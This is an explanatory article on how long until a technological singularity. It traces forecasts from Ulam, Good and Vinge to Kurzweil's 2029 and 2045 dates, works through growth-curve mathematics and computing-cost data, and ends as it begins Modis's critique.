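# How Long Until a Technological Singularity? The Timing Debate from Kurzweil and Bostrom to Today

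## What is a technological singularity, and what would its date mark?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, or the intelligence of machines, accelerates beyond what humans can follow. People have put dates on it since the 1960s. The best-known dates come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level artificial intelligence (AI) in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers have argued for a wider range of years, and critics from several fields doubt that it will happen at all. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because the word "singularity" covers several events that could occur decades apart.

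Mathematicians use "singularity" for a point where a function breaks down. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x approaches zero from above and has no value at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, his obituary of a friend who had pioneered game theory and electronic computing. He recalled a conversation in which the two men discussed how technology kept advancing faster and faster. It seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. His one-sentence remark gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines.

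The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument does not establish how long each round of redesign would take, so the explosion could last a week or a century. It also does not establish when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive.

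### One word, several events

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge brought the word and the mechanism together, first in a 1983 opinion article and then in an influential essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, accelerating technology would produce only a glut of riches that society never properly absorbed. Other writers kept the broader meaning, and by 2010 the term was used so loosely that it needed clarifying.

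*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three senses of the term. In the loose sense, a singularity is any increasingly rapid technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers adopts, it is Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity within a finite time, as a mathematical singularity would require. The choice of sense affects how precisely a singularity can be dated. Unpredictability comes in degrees and has no obvious starting year. An intelligence explosion has at least a beginning that observers could recognize, and only the strict sense gives an exact moment.

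In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead sorted writers by what they claim to know. Kurzweil belongs to the "accelerating change" school, whose strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when it will reach a given threshold. Vinge's "event horizon" school holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear, because doing so would take a mind at least as smart. Good's "intelligence explosion" school, to which Yudkowsky assigned himself, expects progress to leave the old curve once machines do the inventing. The strong forms of these claims are incompatible. Anyone who extends Moore's law (the observed regular doubling of transistors on a chip, often used loosely for computing power per dollar) past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts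 both Vinge and Good. Trends in human engineering can at most be used to predict when an intelligence explosion will start.

Most forecasts concern one of four events. The nearest is usually human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI: AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can do. Definitions vary, however. Chalmers requires only that a system be at least as intelligent as an average human, and he calls a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human AI+. Superintelligence would come later. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defines it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. He excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they accomplish things no individual can, they are not intellects. He points out,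 for example, that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Chalmers's version of superintelligence, AI++, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

Kurzweil's 2045 marks a different event, when machine intelligence far exceeds the sum of human brainpower and people have begun to merge with it. Some economists and forecasters prefer explosive economic growth as the marker because it would show up in statistics. An economy growing 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. Growth would count as explosive if the doubling time fell to something like a year.

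Two people can therefore name different years and still hold the same view of the future, because they are answering different questions. Kurzweil himself gives both 2029 and 2045, so someone who cites the first may not disagree with someone who cites the second. Two people may also both say "2040" when one means a program that can do any office job and the other means a mind beyond human comprehension.

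The time between these events depends on the speed of the transition, which writers call the takeoff. In comments added to his essay in 2003 and reprinted in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, with a soft takeoff lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. In a hard takeoff, human-level AI and superintelligence would arrive at about the same time, but if the takeoff is soft, a single date for "the singularity" means little unless the forecaster says which end of the transition it marks.

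### Four kinds of growth

Writers on the singularity often say "exponential growth" when they mean another kind of growth. The kind of growth determines whether a curve can give a date for the singularity.

If x is a growing quantity, such as computing power, and x' is its rate of increase per year, then growth is exponential when x' = kx, with k a constant. The increase is always the same fraction of what already exists, so the doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/k years. A quantity that doubles every two years rises 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty. No year on the curve is special, because the curve has the same shape at every scale and the apparent bend where it "takes off" moves when one redraws the axes. To get a date from an exponential, a forecaster has to choose a separate threshold, such as an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and find when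 the curve crosses it.

In double exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Doubling times keep shrinking and the quantity x soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date, so the forecaster must again choose a threshold to date the singularity.

The simplest form of hyperbolic growth is x' = kx². The rate of increase is proportional to the square of the level, as it might be if the thing that grows also sets the pace of its own improvement. Starting from x0, the first doubling takes 1/(2k·x0) years. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, because x is twice as large. These times add up to 1/(k·x0), when x becomes infinite. Because the equation gives a date without needing an outside threshold, this is the only curve on the list that fits the strict sense of "singularity".

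An S-curve, or logistic curve, follows x' = kx(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling on x. While x is far below K, the term in parentheses is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. As x approaches K, growth slows toward zero.

In the following table, all four curves start at 1. The exponential doubles every two years. The double exponential starts at the same growth rate, but that rate doubles every ten years. The hyperbola first doubles after two years, and the S-curve starts almost like the exponential but has a ceiling of 1,000.

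| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | (infinite at year 4) | 31 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 3.3 million | – | 506 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | – | 970 |

After two years, an observer could barely tell the four curves apart. After 10, the exponential and the S-curve still differ by only about 3%, well within the error of most measurements of technology, but after 20 the exponential is twice as high as the S-curve. A good fit to past data is therefore not enough to tell which curve a technology is on.

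Whether progress looks exponential also depends on how it is measured. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, plots the strength of computer chess programs in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while the underlying computing power grew exponentially. The post treats this as evidence that exponential inputs can produce merely linear progress, which is a fair warning against inferring intelligence from chip speeds. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, and 400 points multiplies them by ten, so the same linear rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so a claim that it will "grow exponentially" means little unless a unit is specified.

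### The speed explosion

Yudkowsky gave the best-known illustration of a singularity in the strict sense in a 1996 web essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years because human engineers need two years of work to double it. If AI systems of human ability, running on those same computers, take over the engineering, their first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … converges to 4, so computing speed would double infinitely many times, and become infinite, four years after machines match human engineers.

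This is the same hyperbola as in the table, derived differently. After n doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed and the speed is 2ⁿ. Chalmers calls the process a speed explosion and stresses that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines might get faster without getting smarter, or the reverse. He also shows that the two could combine. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and also 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the same four years.

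The economist Robin Hanson objected almost at once. In a mailing-list message, Hanson (1996) argued that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed to justify his assumption that computing power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the designers experience them. The calculation depends on that assumption, but Moore's law records doublings per calendar year under human engineers who did not themselves speed up, so it provides no direct evidence about what happens when they do. Two years later, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible situation. He wrote that nothing justified an endless run of doublings or the assumption that AI systems would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He was no less confident of the outcome, however, and thought the scenario too pessimistic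 because it left out gains in intelligence and new technologies such as molecular manufacturing.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had worked out a more careful version a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled the size of the research community instead of the speed of each researcher. Let c be the capacity of the computer science community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Two assumptions drive the model:

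- Spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper: dc/dt = Rx.
- The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers: d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, the pace he saw in 1985. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive level of spending. With R = 1, enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at starting prices, he calculated that the "infinity point" would come after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth after 21.51, about 17 years later than with R = 1. (An exact solution gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.)

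To estimate a date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, his stand-in for the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If the cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point in roughly 11 more years, around 2036. In an afterthought, he allowed that his brain estimate might be low by a factor of 3 to 10. At his rate of progress, a tenfold error would delay the date by 13 years, though he believed that a second error, in the size of machine needed to match the community, would bring it forward.

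He observed that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, so he did not take this one literally. The weak point in his equations was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past price declines had depended on radically new technologies: vacuum tubes, transistors, and integrated circuits. For technologies nobody had yet discovered, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He settled for an estimate of at least 100-fold growth within the 11 years.

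### Why physics stops the infinity but not the rise

Chalmers notes that the known laws of relativity and quantum mechanics rule out endless doubling, and that finite energy would rule it out even in a classical universe. Bostrom gives the reasons in more detail. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information a given volume can hold with a given amount of energy. Computers could spread into space to gain volume, but no faster than light, so the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the hundredth and two-hundredth years of such an expansion, the volume grows eightfold, while a quantity that doubles every two years grows about 10¹⁵-fold. These limits also rule out hyperbolic growth, which eventually outpaces any exponential.

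None of this is evidence against a very large rise. The human brain weighs about a kilogram and a half, and Chalmers thinks it is unlikely to be near the physical limits. How much room for improvement remains is in dispute. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* reasoned that if the brain is about six orders of magnitude below the practical limits of energy efficiency, hardware could keep improving at current rates for perhaps two decades after matching it. If the brain is already close to those limits, hardware would soon stop becoming more efficient. People could still build more machines, as in Solomonoff's model, but this would take more energy.

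Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the twentieth doubling ends about two minutes before the four years are up. A limit at that level would therefore prevent infinite growth but leave the date almost unchanged.

The last few cycles on that schedule are absurdly short, however. The twentieth would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in two minutes, and factories and experiments do not speed up merely because the designers think faster. If no cycle can take less than a month, the first five doublings proceed as before, the other fifteen take a month each, and the millionfold rise takes a little over five years. If the minimum is a year, the rise takes 21 years, against 40 at the ordinary two-year pace. The speed of the explosion therefore depends on how short a design cycle can physically become,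 and Moore's law does not give that minimum. Evidence on the effect of faster tools is thin and somewhat discouraging. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from the later online debate, imagines Intel's engineers having to work on computers from 1998, and dismisses the idea that their progress would drop back to its 1998 level. Faster tools evidently account for only part of the pace. But the thought experiment leaves the engineers thinking at normal speed, whereas in a speed explosion they would think faster too.

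### The early dates and what they rested on

All of these growth arguments begin at the point when machines match human researchers. They do not give a date for that point, so the early forecasters had to estimate it in other ways.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Part of his reasoning, quoted on the site organism.earth, was that computers would probably come to pulse about a million times faster than the brain, but that an ultraintelligent machine would still need to be "ultraparallel", with many parts working at once. This describes the kind of machine required but gives little indication of how soon anyone could build one.

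Solomonoff was more explicit about his uncertainty. He thought the critical bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. Self-improving programs and machines that read English might follow in as little as five or ten years, and human-level ability in several fields a few years later. His date of 2036 is therefore based on when hardware would become affordable, and holds only if the theory is developed in time.

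Vinge relied on the hardware trend and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He repeated the range in 2003, and as of December 2026 its end is still four years away. He also reported wide disagreement about how much computing power would match the human brain. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain. The majority expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines ten orders of magnitude short. With a doubling every 18 months, three orders of magnitude take 15 years and ten take 50. In his 2003 comments, Vinge considered the strongest argument against a singularity to be that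 people might never learn to organize such hardware into a superhuman mind. He added a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware.

In a 1996 essay, Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would come in 2021, also by extrapolating hardware trends. He later marked the essay obsolete, and Chalmers reports that Yudkowsky no longer endorses the estimate or the argument behind it.

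### Why a single year is a poor forecast

Vinge's range is more informative than Yudkowsky's year because it shows which dates would count as a surprise. A full probability distribution is more informative still. Suppose two forecasters both answer "2036" when asked about human-level AI. One puts the chance at 10% by 2029, 50% by 2036, 75% by 2050 and 90% by 2075. The other puts it at 10% by 2034, 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2039. The first therefore sees an 80% chance that it arrives between 2029 and 2075, and the second sees the same chance for 2034 to 2039. A government that trusts the first forecaster should prepare both for an arrival before 2030 and for another half-century of waiting. One that trusts the second can schedule its work around the mid-2030s. A single year omits this difference. It also omits the possibility that the event never happens, which a distribution can include by giving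 all years combined a probability below 100%.

Vinge gave calendar years partly because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. A date that keeps receding is sometimes a sign of wishful thinking, but a forecaster's date can also recede without any change in their views about the technology. If 2036 passes without human-level AI, the first forecaster, who had put half of the probability after that year, should then name 2050 as the even-odds date.

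## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil first predicted in his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart. He added the 2045 date in 2005 and still holds to both. He derived the dates from a general theory of technological change and a curve showing how much computing $1,000 buys. The theory has changed little since 2001, but his description of the curve has changed enough to move some of his milestones by more than thirty years.

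### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In both, each stage supplies the tools for the next, so the next stage takes less time. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the major steps of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took people tens of thousands of years. By 1000 AD a fundamental change of method took a century or two, and by 2001 it took a few years. Computers follow this pattern, because engineers use each generation of machines to design the next.

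Spending creates a second feedback loop. As a technology delivers more per dollar, people spend more on developing it, and Kurzweil argues that this makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially.

Kurzweil argues that each method, which he calls a paradigm, improves along an S-curve, and that engineers switch to another when it nears its limit. Computing had gone through five paradigms by 2001: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected the fifth, and with it Moore's law, to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The law of accelerating returns is therefore a claim about the whole chain of paradigms. It requires a successor to be ready each time, and the evidence for this is that one was ready the previous four times. Critics answer that progress across the whole chain may also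 follow an S-curve.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in one century

The essay predicts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. This figure follows from assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the first brings 20 years of progress (10 years at twice the 2001 rate), the second 40, the third 80 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460 over the ten decades. If the rate rises smoothly instead of in jumps, the total is about 14,800. Either way, the twenty-first century gets about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicts twenty years of progress by 2014, then another twenty in only seven years.

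The weak point in Kurzweil's argument is its unit, a "year of progress", which nobody can measure. He infers the doubling from how quickly one paradigm replaces another, but his own examples imply a much slower average rate of doubling. Going from a century or two per paradigm in 1000 AD to a few years in 2001 takes five or six halvings over ten centuries. He accounts for this by saying that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which makes the claim hard to test against history.

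Kurzweil also seems to have changed his unit of progress since then. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he predicts 175 years of progress in the next ten years. If the rate of progress doubled every decade, those ten years would produce 14 to 20 years' worth. To reach 175, the rate would have to double about every 19 months, which is close to the doubling time of computing power per dollar. None of this directly affects his dates, because he derives them from computing power alone.

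### The model and the formula

A sidebar in the 2001 essay turns the two feedbacks into equations. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. The model starts from two assumptions:

- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = C1·W.
- Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power, so W is C2 times the accumulated sum (the integral) of V over time.

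The second assumption means dW/dt = C2·V. Substituting the first gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, provided there is some knowledge to start with.

Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because the effects of independent innovations multiply rather than add. But the result is very sensitive to this assumption. If V = C1·Wᵃ, growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. If a is 2, growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity in a finite time, which Kurzweil rules out. If a is ½, so that each addition to knowledge helps less than the last, computing power per dollar grows linearly. The model therefore mostly assumes exponential growth rather than explaining it.

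The data called for something faster than an exponential. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, he wrote that he "didn't get a straight line". Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. To explain this he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N·V, so dW/dt = C1·C2·N·W. The percentage growth rate of W is C1·C2·N, and it rises exponentially along with spending. This is double exponential growth. (The solution printed in the essay multiplies out to an exponent in t², which grows more slowly than a double exponential. The slip does no harm, because the formula he fitted to the data has the right form.)

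That formula is:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 · (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 of machinery performs one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, so the same amount of money buys about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The growth rate rises by a factor of 20.40/6.00, or 3.4, in a century.

Kurzweil needed thresholds to turn the curve into dates. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one human brain. He counted the human race as ten billion brains, which gives a total of 2 × 10²⁶ calculations per second.

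| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 (formula) | Doubling time (formula) | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 years | – |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months | – |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months | one brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 9 months | one brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months | all human brains for $1,000 |
| 2059 | 10³¹ | 7 months | all human brains for one cent |

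The formula reaches each threshold within a year of the date Kurzweil gives. He considered the brain estimate conservatively high and argued that even a large error would shift the dates little. He is right on this curve, where a tenfold error shifts a date in the early 2020s by only three years.

The shape of the curve matters much more, because nearly all of the formula's results for this century depend on its upward bend. A straight line on the logarithmic scale between the formula's values for 1900 and 2000 implies that computing power doubles every 2.1 years. That would move the date for one brain from 2023 to 2048, and the date for all brains from 2049 to 2117.

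Rising spending does not explain the bend in the way Kurzweil's model assumes. In the model, the growth rate rises in step with spending, so the formula's 3.4-fold rise in a century would require spending on computation to grow only 1.2% a year. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's analysis of the 2005 book, Kurzweil put that spending at more than $100 billion a year and expected it to reach $1 trillion by 2030. This tenfold rise would multiply the growth rate by ten in his model, but the formula raises it by only 36% over the same 25 years. Spending must therefore have a far weaker effect than the model assumes, and the bend remains a pattern in old data without a tested cause.

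The formula also has no term for what machines do once they match people. Elsewhere in the essay, Kurzweil imagines scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, who would make a century of progress in an hour, yet his curve has no break at 2029. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about the "accelerating change" school. The omission could make the later dates too late as easily as the bend could make them too early.

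### The software half of the argument

Kurzweil considered hardware with the computing capacity of a human brain necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. The six years between 2023 and 2029 leave some time to develop the software.

Kurzweil preferred to get the software by copying the brain's design. He thought researchers could slice and scan frozen brains, and that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries of living brains and record every connection. He argued that the design must be manageable because the human genome holds only about a billion bytes, most of them redundant, and would compress to about 100 million. As an example, he pointed to researcher Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system, which used five parallel pathways to locate and identify sounds in real time.

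The argument from the genome is weaker than it looks, because the genome's length doesn't indicate how long it will take to decipher. Even a short description can take a very long time. Kurzweil's schedule is also tight, since the scanning robots he thought most practical would arrive about a year after the AI they were meant to inform.

In 2005 Kurzweil supported the timing by noting that the resolution of brain scanners and the databases of scans and models were doubling every year, and that working models soon followed the data. AI Impacts points out that he never converts these trends into years or compares them with hardware progress, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time. Data on the brain can also double every year without understanding of the brain growing as fast.

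AI then advanced mostly by training neural networks and having them read the world's literature, a different route that the 2001 essay had mentioned more briefly. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) attributes the networks' success to cheaper computing. In 1964, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told Kurzweil that stacking many layers of artificial neurons should overcome the limits of Rosenblatt's single-layer network, the Perceptron. But networks with many layers needed more computing power and training data than was practical until the 2010s.

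This history supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware, since cheap computing made an old idea work without a map of the brain. It also undermines his threshold, because the success of a neural network depends heavily on the total computation used to train it, and an estimate of the brain's speed does not give that total.

### From computing power to 2045

The 2045 date needs a further step, because a machine that matches one brain is not yet a singularity in Kurzweil's sense. AI Impacts reconstructs his calculation from the 2005 book as follows:

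1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, it buys 10⁹ such units, or 10²⁶ calculations per second of new capacity each year. This roughly equals all living human brains, which Kurzweil now put at 10²⁶. (He gave a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ for the new capacity.)
2. He did not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough.
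3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. The same $10¹² a year then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He considered that a profound and disruptive transformation, and so dated the singularity to 2045.

Nothing in the calculation justifies a billion as the right multiple. AI Impacts says the figure might serve as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened, but finds it unclear why matching all of humanity in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. The choice greatly affects the date, because a factor of a billion is thirty doublings, which take 45 years at one doubling every eighteen months.

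For Kurzweil's figures to rise from 10¹⁷ in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months, but his own formula gives doubling times of eight to ten months for those years. AI Impacts also notes that he compares the computing capacity added in one year with the total stock of human brains. This matters less, because computers last only a few years, so the capacity added in a year is probably similar to the total in use.

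### How the curve became a straight line

In his recent books and talks, Kurzweil no longer includes the second level of growth, a shortening doubling time, that he fitted to the twentieth century in 2001. He wrote in 2024 that computing power per dollar since 1939 forms a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means a constant doubling time. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called it "an absolutely straight line".

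This can be checked against the totals he now cites. He gives a gain of 75 quadrillion (7.5 × 10¹⁶) for the whole period since 1939, and his 2024 book gives gains for three shorter periods. The last column shows the gains the 2001 formula implies for the same years.

| Period | Gain per dollar, in Kurzweil's later figures | Implied doubling time | Doubling time in the 2001 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
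| 1939–2024 | 75 quadrillion | 18 months | 17 months |
| 1959–2023 | 1.6 trillion | 19 months | 16 months |
| 1969–2016 | 2.8 billion | 18 months | 16 months |
| 2005–2023 | 11,200 | 16 months | 12 months |

The doubling time has shortened slightly at most, and it never settled at the one year Kurzweil reported in 2001. The formula gives a gain of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, twenty times the gain he reports.

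A steady line is also consistent with a modified version of his model. Suppose that knowledge (W) has diminishing returns for computing power per dollar (V), with V = C1·W^0.8, while spending keeps growing exponentially. Computing power per dollar then grows at a constant rate, four times the growth rate of spending. If spending rises about 12% a year, computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. Once spending levels off, each doubling takes longer than the last.

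Computing power per dollar has fallen well behind the formula. The Next Big Idea Club article gives half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, or 5 × 10¹⁴ per $1,000, after 85 years of growth, in about 2024. The formula gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ for that year, 46 times as much, and reaches 5 × 10¹⁴ in late 2018. If prices have kept improving at the pace of 2005–2023, $1,000 buys about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations per second in 2026, while the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁷, about 80 times as much. Inflation since 2001 accounts for less than a factor of two of that gap.

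By Kurzweil's own numbers, the computing power of one brain cost about $40,000 in 2024. He had expected it to cost $1,000 by 2023. An AI company can easily afford the difference, so the miss only slightly weakens the case for 2029. It weakens the case for the later milestones much more, as the following table shows. The table starts from 5 × 10¹⁴ in 2024 and applies his two steady rates.

| Milestone | Kurzweil's date | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 16 months |
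|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 buys one brain (2 × 10¹⁶) | 2023 | 2032 | 2031 |
| A year's new computers match all brains (10¹⁷ per $1,000) | early 2030s | 2035 | 2034 |
| A year's new computers are a billion times all brains (10²⁶ per $1,000) | 2045 | 2080 | 2074 |
| $1,000 buys all human brains (2 × 10²⁶) | 2049 | 2082 | 2075 |

The starting value is uncertain. In the Science Friday interview, Kurzweil cited 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, which would make the gain since 1939 only about 19 quadrillion-fold. Using that figure for 2023 delays every date by about two more years.

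With steady growth, $1 trillion spent on computers in 2045 would buy roughly 80 to 280 times the capacity of all human brains. That might well transform the world, but it is millions of times short of the billionfold level Kurzweil used to set the date. Higher spending could close only part of the gap. If capacity per dollar doubles every eighteen months, each tenfold increase in the yearly budget means reaching that level five years sooner. Reaching it by 2045 would take more than $10 million trillion a year. Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 therefore depends on the growth rate itself increasing, which he no longer sees in the data.

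### What he has said since 2024

Kurzweil has kept his 2029 date, and he sets a demanding standard for what should happen by then. He expects an AI to pass the Turing test under rules he agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which he describes as much harder than other versions. He says a machine able to pass would have to hide its abilities, since instant answers to any mathematical problem would give it away. In a 2025 podcast interview, TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he defined AGI as matching experts in every field at once, which no human can do. This is a much higher standard than Chalmers's average human, so AI could reach human level by other people's definitions some years before it does by his.

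His account of how he got 2029 has also become simpler. He told Science Friday that he had put human ability at about a trillion calculations per second and read the date off his chart. If he meant a trillion per dollar, the unit of the chart, then $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a twentieth of his 2001 estimate for one brain. Reaching a trillion per dollar from 135 billion takes three doublings, or about four years, which leads to the late 2020s. The date still fits the slower curve partly because the threshold has fallen too. In the same interview he said that AGI would probably come sooner than 2029 but that he saw no reason to change the prediction.

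The meaning of 2045 has shifted more. In the 2024 book, the singularity is when people merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, and expand their intelligence millions of times. The website LifeArchitect.ai has transcribed several of his talks in *Ray Kurzweil*. In one from October 2024, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take until 2045 if AI reaches human level by 2029 and keeps doubling. Kurzweil answered that machines would surpass people in the 2030s, but the singularity would come only when people had merged with them. He also rejected a hard takeoff and expected growth to remain exponential. In March 2025 he told an audience in Barcelona that 2045 had become "a conservative estimate".

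A millionfold expansion requires twenty doublings. Starting in 2025, these would take until 2045 at the yearly doubling Kurzweil mentioned to Science Friday, or until about 2052 at the sixteen-month doubling in his book. His forecast now also depends on molecule-sized robots, whose arrival cannot be predicted from the price of chips. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* reports an October 2025 lecture in which he said that these robots would enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s and connect it to the cloud.

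His dates had not changed by late 2026. In September, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still expected human-level AI around 2029 and a millionfold gain in intelligence by 2045. That same month, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that he had become an adviser to Subsense, which is developing a brain–computer interface that needs no surgery, so he has a professional stake in the merger he predicts. In his most recent remarks, published in November in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as something people made to expand who they are and said this expansion would be exponential, but he gave no year.

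Other people repeat the dates but give them different meanings. *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, Diamandis's early 2026 post in the Metatrends newsletter, gives 2045 as Kurzweil's date for AI to surpass all human intelligence combined and begin improving itself. But in Kurzweil's 2005 calculation, computers match all human brains more than a decade earlier, and his 2024 book places self-improving AI in the 2030s.

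## Have the trends behind Kurzweil's dates held?

Computing power per dollar, the trend that matters most to Kurzweil's dates, rose steadily up to 2023, though more slowly than his 2001 formula implied. Critics have argued that this growth must soon level off, or that it will not produce intelligent software. The first argument comes mainly from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose historical data Kurzweil used in his 2005 book. The second comes from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves. Modis also published his own forecasts, several of which are now old enough to check.

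### The sevenfold limit

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) starts from the premise that natural growth always follows an S-curve, as a rabbit population does in a fenced field. He asks how much more a trend can grow after it reaches what Kurzweil calls its "knee", the point where growth begins to look explosive.

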